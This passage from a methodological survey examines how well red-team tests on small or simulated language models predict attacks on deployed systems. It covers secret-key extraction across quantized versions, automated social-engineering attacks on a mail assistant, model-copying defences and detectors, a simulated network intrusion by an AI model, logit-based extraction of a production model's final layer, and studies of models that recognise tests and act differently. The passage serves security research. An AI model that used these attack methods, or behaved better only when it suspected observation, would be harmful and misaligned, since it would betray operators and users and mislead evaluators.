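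Two further criteria in the framework are statistical validity, which is whether there are enough data for a reliable estimate, and internal validity, which is whether the change really caused the result. Small models do well on both because researchers can repeat controlled experiments on them as often as they like. But more runs on a stand-in only give a more precise leak rate for the stand-in. König and colleagues stress that tests on small models alone cannot establish that a result carries over to large ones, so experiments at the larger scale are also needed.

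They use "proxy model" only for a model trained with a scaled-down version of the target's own recipe. Prediction can work very well under that condition, and they cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. They also cite several studies in which such predictions held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. A security researcher who uses a small Llama model to represent GPT-4 changes the recipe as well as the size, so the successful predictions only weakly support that substitution.

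König and colleagues are concerned with changes to training, but the distinction between external and construct validity is also useful for attacks on a finished system. Researchers who put a smaller model into the mail assistant have to address doubts about external validity. If they also paste the attacker's instruction into the conversation instead of sending it by e-mail, they have to address doubts about construct validity as well.

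### Fine-tuning in place of pre-training

Retraining a large model from scratch to see how readily it leaks one document is far too expensive, so researchers often train a finished model further on a small set of documents (fine-tuning) and then try to extract them. König and colleagues use this as their main example of a procedure that measures the wrong effect.

In pre-training, the long first stage of training, a model typically goes through its data once. In a fine-tuning experiment, it typically trains on the same few documents several times, and trains on them last. König and colleagues cite evidence that leakage increases with the number of passes, and that models usually forget examples from early in a single pass. Fine-tuning experiments therefore tend to overstate how much pre-training data leaks. A developer who relies on them may accept a less capable model for the sake of unnecessary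 protection.

Whether this is an error depends on the claim. If a company fine-tunes a model on its customers' e-mails, fine-tuning is the right procedure to test, ideally with the same number of passes. The Enron experiment by Wang and Asokan, who trained existing models further on old e-mails, is good evidence about that situation but weaker evidence about e-mails in pre-training data. Pre-training also repeats some text, because popular text appears on the web many times. For a software licence copied onto thousands of pages, several passes may be more realistic than one.

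Researchers can avoid the substitution by planting text in a pre-training run. König and colleagues describe a design by Steinke and colleagues that randomly selects which planted examples go into the training data and uses the rest as controls, so a single run provides many comparisons. But the examples all affect the same parameters, so training on one may change the result for another, and adding many may change the model. Most teams can also afford to pre-train only a small model, so they gain construct validity but still have to show external validity.

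### The surrogate fallacy in published research

The surrogate fallacy is drawing conclusions about one model from tests on another that nobody has shown to represent it. Evertz and colleagues checked 72 papers for this and eight other pitfalls, and found at least one of the nine in every paper. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently and then discussed their disagreements.

The reviewers found the surrogate fallacy in 34 papers, or 47%. It was present throughout 14 papers, in part of 19, and likely in one. Only five of the 34 discussed the problem. The reviewers' definition also covers untested claims about other quantization levels and claims about a chat website based on API tests, since the website may have its own content moderation and hidden instructions.

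The 47% is a rough figure, because the reviewers often disagreed about this pitfall at first. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the lowest of the nine pitfalls and about half the average. This may be partly because their guidelines had them count only explicit claims about untested models, but also mark very vague claims about "LLMs" as partly affected. The 14 papers affected throughout are probably the clearer cases. The share among papers on extraction could be quite different, because only about half of the 72 papers study the security or safety of language models themselves, and the rest use the models for tasks such as finding bugs.

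Evertz and colleagues recommend that researchers either limit their claims to the exact models they tested or test a diverse, representative sample of the class of models they want to describe.

### Quantization and model versions

They also measured how much the leak rate can vary between versions of nominally the same model. They put a secret key in the system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and tried to extract it with 16 types of attack, aiming for 1,000 attempts on each version. They got the open models as ready-made files from two sources, Ollama and TheBloke. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model revealed the key.

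| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

Evertz and colleagues observe that heavily quantized models appear more vulnerable. That is true of CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, but the 2-bit Llama 2 from Ollama had the lowest rate in the table, perhaps because so much rounding left it unable to follow instructions, including the attacker's.

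The source of the file sometimes mattered more than the number of bits. The two unquantized copies of CodeLlama leaked about equally often, but at 8 bits the rate was 14% for one source and 63% for the other. All the CodeLlama percentages for TheBloke are multiples of 1/98, so they probably come from about 100 attempts instead of 1,000, but the gap is still much too large to be chance. Its cause can't be determined from this experiment, and could be as mundane as how the software formats the conversation. A report that gave only "CodeLlama, 8-bit" would omit the source of the file, which is needed to tell these two results apart.

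Commercial models varied too. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key in 16.1% of attempts, up from 4.6% for the November 2023 version. The two versions of GPT-4 leaked it in 9.6% and 8.1% of attempts, and the three versions of GPT-4o in 1.0% or less. Versions also matter when a model is the judge. In a separate test, one version of GPT-4 recognised 82% of hateful posts and another recognised 41%.

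The unquantized Llama 2 leaked in 6% or 11% of attempts, depending on the source. It would have been a reasonable stand-in for GPT-4 in this test, but it would have overstated GPT-4o's leak rate at least sixfold. Researchers could only have found this out by testing the larger models.

### Moving an attack to another model

Zhang and Yang tested transfer more directly. Their automated search had found attacks against GPT-4.1 mini, and they ran these on other models playing the same defender. The table gives the average leak velocity, which counts early leaks more heavily, in the five scenarios from the search. In the first round, the attacker made false claims of consent and urgency against a defender with general privacy advice. In the second, the attacker posed as the data subject against a defender with instructions to confirm consent.

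| Model under attack | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 69.1% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 76.0% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 43.9% | 9.4% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 48.8% | 11.7% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 50.3% | 21.9% |

In the GPT-4.1 family, the smallest model's leak rate was neither an upper nor a lower limit for the larger models. The middle-sized model leaked most in both rounds, and the largest leaked least. One might expect an upper limit because a smaller model could be weaker against attack, or a lower limit because it could be less able to do what the attacker wants.

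Part of the reason is that the search had tailored the attacks to GPT-4.1 mini. Zhang and Yang conclude that they were somewhat overfitted to it, since they usually worked less well even on a weaker model. On GPT-4.1 nano, the supposedly stronger second attack did worse than the first against the same consent instructions, with a leak velocity of 17.1% versus 29.3%.

Separate searches against each of the three GPT-4.1 models found attacks that were most effective on the smallest model and least effective on the largest. Even on the full GPT-4.1, where no attack worked in the first steps, the search eventually found significant vulnerabilities. The 6.8% in the table shows how well an attack developed on another model worked, so an attacker who can practise on GPT-4.1 itself may do considerably better.

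The attack works only if the model is both able and willing to carry it out. Suppose that a small model can complete the necessary steps in 50% of runs and goes along with the attacker in 80% of those. The figures are 90% and 70% for a medium model, and 99% and 30% for a large one. The leak rates are then 40%, 63% and 30%, so the medium model leaks most even though ability rises with size and willingness falls. Both effects appeared in the simulation, where GPT-4.1 nano often failed to reply because it mishandled its tools, and GPT-4.1 often failed to reply because it was wary.

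The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released with open weights, don't support a simple rule about size either. Zhang and Yang write that the larger model was usually the more robust defender, but in their results it leaked more than the smaller one in three of the five combinations of attack and defence. How long a model reasons before acting can matter as much as its size. In the second round, the leak velocity of gpt-oss 20B rose from 11.7% at the low reasoning setting to 27.2% at medium. Models tended to assert early in their reasoning that they had consent, and more reasoning rarely corrected the mistake.

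Stand-ins can also mislead a team that is developing defences. Zhang and Yang repeated part of their search using GPT-4.1 nano as either the attacker or the defender, because it costs a quarter as much as GPT-4.1 mini. They then tested the resulting defences on GPT-4.1 mini against the second-round attack. These defences cut the leak velocity from 42.2% to between 20.7% and 23.3%, whereas defences from searches that used GPT-4.1 mini throughout cut it to about 7%.

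All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond quite differently to the same attacks, so the percentages are of little use as estimates for current products. They are still good evidence that researchers can't tell from a model's size alone whether to adjust a result up or down.

### What small models predict well

Small models can be good predictors of how a change in training data will affect larger ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on each of ten training sets and measured each model's loss on six collections of test text. Loss is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the correct next token. Training sets that gave a small model a relatively low loss generally did the same for the largest model, which had 760 million parameters.

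A model with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computing power than the largest, predicted well how changes in training data would affect the largest model. The smallest models, trained with 370 times less, still did well on four of the six collections but poorly on the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA. On some tasks, small models predicted these effects even though their own answers were no better than guesses. A stand-in that never completes an attack might also help researchers see which changes would make a larger model leak more, though Khaddaj and colleagues did not test attacks.

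Most claims about attacks also require more than a high correlation. Suppose that three defences leave leak rates of 1%, 2% and 3% on a small model and 10%, 20% and 30% on a large one. The correlation is perfect and the best defence is the same on both models, but the small model's leak rates are ten times too low. The small model would therefore be useful for choosing a defence, but unreliable for testing whether an attack on the large model succeeds in at least 1% of runs.

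The predictions were also less reliable for individual test items than for averages, especially on SQuAD. That matters to an attacker who wants one particular passage. The Pythia experiments by More and colleagues showed that some passages can be extracted from a smaller model but not from a larger one.

*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) offers more mixed evidence. On a set of mathematics problems, large models became steadily more accurate as training went on, but the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model was noisy and tended to fall. Someone relying on the small model would have wrongly expected further training to make the large models less accurate.

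Koh and colleagues then changed the measure. They had a much stronger model write a solution to each problem and calculated the probability that the small model gave to each token of it. They gave more weight to tokens the stronger model was more confident about, so that the steps of the argument counted for more than the formatting. Across six reasoning benchmarks, this measure predicted the accuracy of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters with an average error of about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. It also predicted better than plain accuracy measured on models 7 to 13 times larger than the small one.

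This success depended on favourable conditions. The small and large models were trained on the same data, and Koh and colleagues could fit the curve relating the two only by using results from the large models. A fitted curve did work on models trained on a second dataset, though only up to 7 billion parameters.

König and colleagues point out that if an ability appears only above a certain model size, researchers can't study it in smaller models. The results with the new measure suggest that some abilities seem absent from small models only because the usual score is too coarse. For the mail assistant, researchers could record the probability that a small model gives to the account number at the point where the model would have to write it, even if it never does. They would need to test separately whether this probability predicts leaks from a larger model, because Koh and colleagues didn't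 study attacks either.

Attack success may also be harder to predict than loss or reasoning, which tend to improve as developers add parameters and data. How readily a model refuses depends heavily on its safety training, which a developer can change between two models of the same size, or even between two versions of one model.

### Testing whether the result transfers

If researchers want to use small models as evidence about larger ones, they can turn the assumption that results transfer into a prediction and test it. For the account-number attack, they might do the following:

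1. Choose at least three sizes from each of at least two model families, and run them with the same precision, context length, tools and instructions.
2. Run the positive control on each model, with the user asking it to send the number to the accountant.
3. Run one fixed attack on every model, then develop a new attack for each model with the same search budget, and record the success rate of every step.
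4. Write down the expected success rate on the largest model available, with a range outside which the prediction fails.
5. Run the attack on that model and report the result either way.

Suppose the attack succeeds in 5%, 10% and 19% of runs on models from one family with 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The odds of success roughly double each time the size is multiplied by four. Continuing the trend predicts a success rate of about 33% for a model with 128 billion parameters, and the researchers might accept any result from 20% to 45% as consistent with that prediction. If the attack then succeeds in 40 of 300 runs, or 13%, the prediction has failed, and they should limit their claim to the models they tested.

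The GPT-4.1 family shows how easily this can happen. In both rounds, the leak velocity rose from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-4.1 mini, but the velocity fell for GPT-4.1, to 52.2% in the first round and 6.8% in the second. A researcher who had tested only nano and mini would probably have predicted a further rise.

Fixing the prediction in advance matters because many curves can fit three points, and a researcher who has already seen the fourth can choose one that passes through it. Koh and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their methods and four permitted types of curve before the experiments.

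The test needs at least two model families. If they show opposite trends, averaging them would hide the most useful result, that how a model is trained matters more than its size. Even if the trends agree, the reason may be that both developers used similar data and safety training.

A successful prediction is fairly good evidence about somewhat larger models in the same families. It is much weaker evidence about a commercial model, because developers often keep even the number of parameters secret, and without it researchers can't tell where on the trend the model belongs.

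## What the simulation leaves out

Even researchers who can run the commercial model itself, rather than a stand-in, test it without most of what surrounds it in a real deployment. The simulated mail assistant has no other customers or security staff, and its attacker may send the same message in every run. Some of these omissions make the attack look more dangerous than it is, and others less.

### Which way each omission biases the result

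| Left out | Usual effect on the measured success rate | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Too high | The attack needs only a few requests |
| Account checks | Too high | New accounts are cheap |
| Output filters | Too high | The secret leaves in a form that the filter misses |
| Human responders | Too high | The attacker can trick them into helping |
| Changes of model version | Either way | The operator stays on one version |
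| Messy real data | Either way | The attack doesn't involve searching |
| Other users' traffic | Too low, if the simulation includes a detector | The product has no detector |
| Attackers who adapt | Too low | The attacker gets no feedback |

Rate limits and account checks mainly hinder attackers who need many replies. A limit of 100 messages a day makes no difference to someone who plans to send 20. Account checks may only add to an attacker's costs, since the people running the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported replaced the accounts it banned. At a hypothetical $5 each, the 24,000 accounts used in those campaigns would have cost $120,000, which a rival company could afford but a student couldn't.

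If the simulation left out an output filter, researchers can estimate the filter's effect by running it on the logged messages afterwards. If 216 of 1,000 runs leaked the account number and the filter would have blocked 150 of those leaks, the attack's success rate falls from 21.6% to 6.6%. This assumes that the assistant gives up when the filter blocks a message. If it rewords the message and tries again, the true rate is higher.

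Human responders are harder to add to the simulation afterwards, and how much they matter depends on what the attacker is trying to extract. A user who finds a strange message in the sent folder can warn the bank, but the attacker already has the number. Staff who notice a copying campaign halfway through can still prevent half the loss. People can also make an attack easier, for instance if a support worker unblocks the attacker's address after a complaint.

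A real mailbox is larger and messier than a simulated one, so the assistant may retrieve the wrong number. But the right number may also be in 30 old messages instead of one, which gives the assistant more chances to find it.

Zhang and Yang's automated search showed that fixed attacks can make a system look much safer than it is. The omissions also affect one another. That search took hundreds of conversations per scenario, so a strict rate limit might have prevented it.

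Leaving out monitoring, classifiers and bans is realistic when the simulated attacker extracts training text from a downloaded model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that developers can't apply these safeguards everywhere once a model's parameters are public.

### What a simulation can and cannot establish

A simulation with a planted secret and working controls can show that a mechanism works under stated conditions, for example, that a certain kind of message makes this version of the assistant send out the account number. It can also show that a defence changes the result, because researchers can run the same attack with and without the defence, keeping everything else the same. Neither conclusion requires the simulation to match the real product in every respect.

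A simulation can't show how often attacks occur, because the researchers decide how many to run. It can't show whether staff would notice an attack, because the staff are either scripted or left out. It also can't measure the resulting harm, because an invented account number doesn't give access to real money. Evidence on these points has to come from the operator's logs, incident records and people who do the work.

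The conclusion about a defence also applies only to the attacks that researchers tried against it.

### Ten defences against copying

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of attacks that copy a model's abilities. Earlier studies had used different models, data and query budgets, so a stronger result might have come from an easier test. To compare six attacks, Liu and colleagues gave each the same target, the same small starting model and usually 1,000 queries. They also tested ten defences and two adaptive attacks.

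The researchers measured the copy's accuracy on six sets of questions and how closely its replies resembled the target's on 3,000 other prompts. A similarity score of 1 means a perfect match, and two unrelated texts would score about 0. No attack came first on every measure. Without defences, the SODA attack had the highest accuracy (61.12%, against 61.10% for SeqKD), while QEDKS produced the replies most similar to the target's.

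The defence experiments covered only three attacks, SeqKD, SODA and QEDKS, and used a different pair of models. SeqKD trains the copy directly on the target's answers to a fixed pool of questions. SODA uses the same answers but also trains the copy to prefer them to its own. QEDKS starts from a few questions and generates follow-ups. The table gives the results for ADS, a defence that alters the target's answers to make them less useful for training.

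| Attack | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, ADS | Similarity, no defence | Similarity, ADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | −0.019 | −0.044 |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 0.142 | −0.074 |

With ADS, QEDKS fell from first to last on similarity but remained first on accuracy, so whether ADS changed the ranking depends on which of the two the attacker wants. A second defence of this type, DOGe, slightly improved the QEDKS copy on both measures. The third, Trace Rewriting, slightly lowered the scores of all three attacks. It also put SeqKD ahead of SODA on accuracy, but only by 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to interpret without repeated training runs.

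The choice of models affected the accuracy ranking more than any of these defences did. With no defence, QEDKS was 2 percentage points less accurate than SeqKD on the first pair of models and almost 6 points more accurate on the second.

Three other defences try to recognise an attack from its queries. Two of them flagged every batch of QEDKS queries. On the SeqKD batches, whose questions resemble ordinary use, one of the two flagged none and the other flagged 5%. An operator who tested these two detectors only against QEDKS would overestimate how well they detect attacks.

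The benchmark measures detection separately from copying, so the QEDKS attacker still received all 1,000 answers. If the operator had closed the account after the first flagged batch of 50 queries, the attacker would have had at most 50 answers to train on. Leaving out account closure exaggerates the danger from QEDKS but makes little difference to the estimated danger from SeqKD.

Larger query budgets didn't reliably help. SeqKD's accuracy was 60.7% with 100 queries and 60.5% with 10,000. The small model could probably answer most of these questions before the attack, but the comparison of attacks doesn't include its score before training, so it is hard to tell how much ability any attack transferred. These results therefore don't show that rate limits are useless, and companies that make millions of queries presumably expect to gain something from them.

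Controls were especially important for defences that try to prove copying afterwards. Three of these hide a statistical mark in the target's answers and look for it in the copy. One of them, Radioactivity, gave a p-value of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for the QEDKS copy, but it also gave 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ for a copy trained on unmarked answers, so the signal didn't come from the mark. Without that control, the first result would have looked like overwhelming evidence. Another defence, DuFFin, compares a suspect model's answers with the target's. It gave a higher score to a model that was not a copy (0.705) than to any real copy (at most 0.467), perhaps because the non-copy belonged to the same family as the target.

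In the two adaptive attacks, the attacker tries to remove any hidden mark by automatically rewording the target's answers before training on them. Both methods lowered Radioactivity's signal in a SeqKD copy, but that signal was already too weak to count as evidence before rewording (p = 0.31). The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether a strong mark would survive. Rewording also made the copies worse. Similarity fell from 0.377 to 0.173 with one method and to 0.088 with the other, and the second method also cut accuracy from 58% to 49%.

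The attackers in this benchmark see only text, so it does not cover attacks that use token probabilities or attacks on the parameters or internals of a model the attacker has a copy of. Liu and colleagues did not attack a production service, so their tests did not include real request limits, account checks or staff. They studied only attacks that copy a model's abilities, and their rankings may not apply to attacks that extract training text or private data.

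### Rare attacks and false alarms

Liu and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rate from only four held-back batches of ordinary queries, so the measured rate could only be a multiple of 25%. The two detectors that recognised QEDKS flagged none of the four batches, which is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 53% at 95% confidence.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be far too high for a real service, because nearly all of its traffic is harmless. A hypothetical detector might catch 90% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of ordinary sessions. In a test with 1,000 sessions of each kind, it would raise 900 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be real.

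Now suppose that one session in 10,000 is an attack. A million sessions then contain 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 90. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 sessions, or 9,999. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are real, which is about 0.9%. In general, if $b$ is the share of sessions that are attacks, $d$ the share of attacks the detector catches and $f$ the share of ordinary sessions it flags, then

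$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

The detector is equally good in both cases; only $b$ has changed. But if staff need five minutes for each alarm, they would spend about 840 hours finding 90 attacks in the second case. They would probably make the detector less sensitive or start to ignore it, and more attacks would get through than the simulation suggested.

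Half of the alarms would be real only if the detector flagged no more than about one ordinary session in 11,000. Researchers would need about 33,000 ordinary sessions without a false alarm to show at 95% confidence that its rate is that low. A simulation with a few hundred scripted sessions can't provide this evidence, and scripted sessions probably lack the odd but innocent requests that cause false alarms.

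Combining evidence from several sessions helps. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, every account has 20 sessions, and the operator investigates an account after three flagged sessions. Nearly all attackers would reach three flags. If false alarms were independent, about one ordinary account in 1,000 would too, so about 9% of investigated accounts would belong to attackers. In practice, the share would be lower because a user who writes one strange request will often write others. This approach is useful against copying, which takes many sessions, but of little use against someone who needs a single reply.

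### A simulated company network

AISI's tests of AI systems as hackers are a useful example of a long attack simulated without defenders, because AISI published both the results and an account of what the simulation left out. The tests involve intrusion into a computer network rather than extraction from a model, so the AI system is the attacker and the targets are ordinary computers.

The simulated network, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers in four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

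AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With only 10 attempts, one run changes the rate by 10 percentage points, and the 95% interval for 3 successes is about 7% to 65%.

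The two Mythos Preview results also show how a model can change under the same name. The difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be chance, but the newer version also completed a second simulated network that the earlier one had failed to complete. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined conflicting claims about the model in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* and found that some people had been describing an earlier version.

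AISI explains that its simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones because they lack active defenders and defensive tools, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own once given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. In July, AISI reported that the networks still lacked these defences, though it had announced plans to add them.

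By a rough calculation, if defenders had a 5% chance of stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps, about 19% (0.95³²) of otherwise successful attacks would get through, and a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. With the same defenders, 81% of otherwise successful four-step attacks, like the one on the mail assistant, would still get through. Omitting monitoring therefore affects results for long attacks more than for short ones. The 12% may be too low, since a model that had to avoid alarms might act more carefully.

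AISI's token limit biases the result in the other direction, toward understating the risk. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI found that performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better.

### Models that recognise a test

The model may also notice that it is in a simulation. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, roughly the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

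Li and colleagues treat such scores as an upper bound on what models notice, because the scores come from asking models directly. Models seldom mention being tested unless asked. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned a test in their written reasoning less than 5% of the time in every condition. The average was 2.7% when the researchers' cues came from the user and 0.9% when they came through a tool, which is how an attacker's e-mail reaches a mail assistant. These figures may miss some cases, since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that a model can recognise a test and act on it without mentioning it.

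The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than 1% between how often they complied with requests when they believed they were being observed and when they didn't. But when Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because it mentioned being tested so often.

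A model's written remarks about being tested may not be what changes its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one model, recognising tests and refusing requests partly share internal mechanisms, and that the written remarks explained only 4–10% of the change in refusals.

Most of this research is about the model's own conduct, such as whether it behaves well only when someone is watching. The mail assistant, by contrast, faces an outsider who is trying to deceive it. None of these studies measured how often a model leaks a planted secret to such an attacker, so they are at best indirect evidence about extraction.

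A simulation could understate or overstate the risk if the model suspects it is being tested. A model that suspects a safety test may guard an account number more carefully than it would for a real user, which would make the risk look smaller. But in *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability than when it treated them as a test of its boundaries. A model that takes the attacker's message for an instruction-following exercise may leak more in the simulation than in real use.

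A model's recognition that it is being tested biases the result only if it comes from something absent in the real product. An e-mail with hidden instructions may look like a test wherever the model reads it. If that makes the model cautious, it should be just as cautious in a real mailbox, and the simulated leak rate needs no correction. Invented names, a mailbox with 12 messages or an address ending in ".test" are more serious problems because the model would rarely encounter them in real use.

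Researchers can check for this by running the same attack in two versions of the simulation, one with such clues and one with as few as possible. If the number leaks in 216 of 1,000 runs of the first version and 300 of 1,000 runs of the second, the clues are making the assistant look safer than it is. Similar rates would be reassuring, though both versions might still contain a clue the researchers overlooked. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition of a test depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was, so a believable request may help more than thousands of extra messages in the assistant's mailbox.

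## Confirming the attack on the deployed system and wording the claim

Only a test on the real product can show whether an attack that works in simulation also gets past everything the simulation left out. This test runs on someone else's computers and may expose other people's data, so researchers test in stages and often have good reason to stop early.

| Stage | What it adds | Good reasons to stop there |
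|---|---|---|
| Model with known answers | Evidence that the method gives correct results | The claim is only about the method |
| Realistic simulation | A success rate against stated defences | The operator refuses a live test, or the test would expose other people's data |
| Limited, authorised live test | Evidence that the attack works on the product | A few successes answer the question, and more would only add to the harm |
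| Confirmation by the provider | Evidence that the extracted information is genuine | The provider won't cooperate |
| Disclosure | A chance for the provider to fix the weakness and for others to check the result | Full details would help attackers before a fix exists |

Many countries make it a crime to access a computer system without authorisation, and good intentions may not be a defence. Testers may need authorisation from more than one company. If the mail assistant's operator rents its language model from a developer, the operator can permit attacks on its own filters and tools, but probably not on the developer's model.

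Terms of service may forbid a test that would otherwise be legal. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities Through Distillation*, OpenAI's services agreement prohibits customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Researchers who have to train a copy to measure how well copying works would be wise to ask the provider first.

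Researchers testing the mail assistant can avoid other people's data by opening their own accounts and planting the number themselves. They can't plant data in text that a commercial model has already learned, so a successful prompt may return a stranger's phone number. The best they can do is decide in advance how few such results they need, and delete them afterwards.

If the operator refuses permission, the researchers still have their simulation result and should claim only what it supports. The refusal isn't evidence of whether the product is vulnerable.

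### One layer of a production model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, took an attack on model parameters from open models to commercial ones with the provider's help. Their target was the final layer. A language model turns a prompt $p$ into a list of $h$ numbers, $g(p)$, and the final layer $W$ converts these into a score for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

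$$z = W g(p)$$

The software then turns the scores $z$ into probabilities. The hidden dimension $h$ is much smaller than $l$. In the smallest LLaMA model, $h$ is 4,096 and $l$ is 32,000.

So the scores can't vary freely. If $h$ were 2 and $l$ were 3, each list of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. An attacker who collected enough points could see that they lay on a plane, which gives $h = 2$, and work out its tilt, which gives partial information about $W$. Carlini and colleagues did the same in thousands of dimensions and recovered $\tilde{W} = W G$, where $G$ is an $h \times h$ grid of numbers that the attacker doesn't know.

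They first tried this on six open models, whose true values are public. The attack found $h$ to within 1 for five of them. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, and they showed that this model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. To check the recovered layers, they chose the $G$ that fitted best and measured the remaining error. The error for randomly chosen parameters was roughly 30 to 670 times larger.

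They then attacked five OpenAI models, the only production models for which they could get advance permission.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

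Extracting the final layers of ada and babbage cost $16 in total, which is the basis for the paper's claim of "under $20". The researchers found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5-turbo but, to protect its parameters, did not extract the layer. The "under $2,000" in the abstract is therefore an estimate for a step they did not carry out, and it applies only to the cheaper of two versions of the model. The paper says in one sentence that both attacks succeeded on all five models, but its results table marks layer extraction as "not implemented" for three of them.

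These prices also leave out how long the attacks would take. The attack on ada's layer needed up to 20 million queries, and the estimates for GPT-3.5-turbo allow for up to 400 million. At 500 requests a minute, the limit on a cheap GPT-4 subscription in 2024, the first would take about four weeks and the second about a year and a half.

Outsiders could not check the production results, because OpenAI had never published the models' dimensions or parameters. OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right, and the researchers confirmed that the two extracted layers nearly matched the real ones. One of the researchers worked at OpenAI, so the confirmation was not fully independent, but the company had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product. The researchers then deleted the data and, at OpenAI's request, withheld the dimensions of the GPT-3.5-turbo models.

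The same weakness affected GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. Carlini and colleagues shared the attack with every vulnerable service they knew of before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. The fixes also affected customers, because the attack used API features that they used for legitimate work. Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same vulnerability at about the same time. This supports the argument for publishing, since attackers could presumably have discovered it too.

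The attack recovered only a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the final layer has 32,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million, parameters, which is roughly 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is about 0.4%. Even this layer comes out scrambled by the unknown $G$, and the researchers saw no obvious way to reach the other layers. A model can't run with only its final layer, and the researchers found no immediate practical use for that layer. The hidden dimension may be more useful, because it often correlates with a model's total parameter count, which many developers keep secret.

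### Books from four chat models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from commercial chat models. They had no provider to confirm their results, but they could compare the output with the books. Published novels also suit a live test because they don't contain strangers' private data.

Cooper and colleagues had already found which books Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, had memorised heavily, and Ahmed and colleagues took most of their 13 books from that list. This is a sound way to use a stand-in, because Llama's results only guided the choice of books and the evidence came from the commercial models. However, the sample is unrepresentative, since a book that one model has memorised is probably more likely than most to have been memorised by another.

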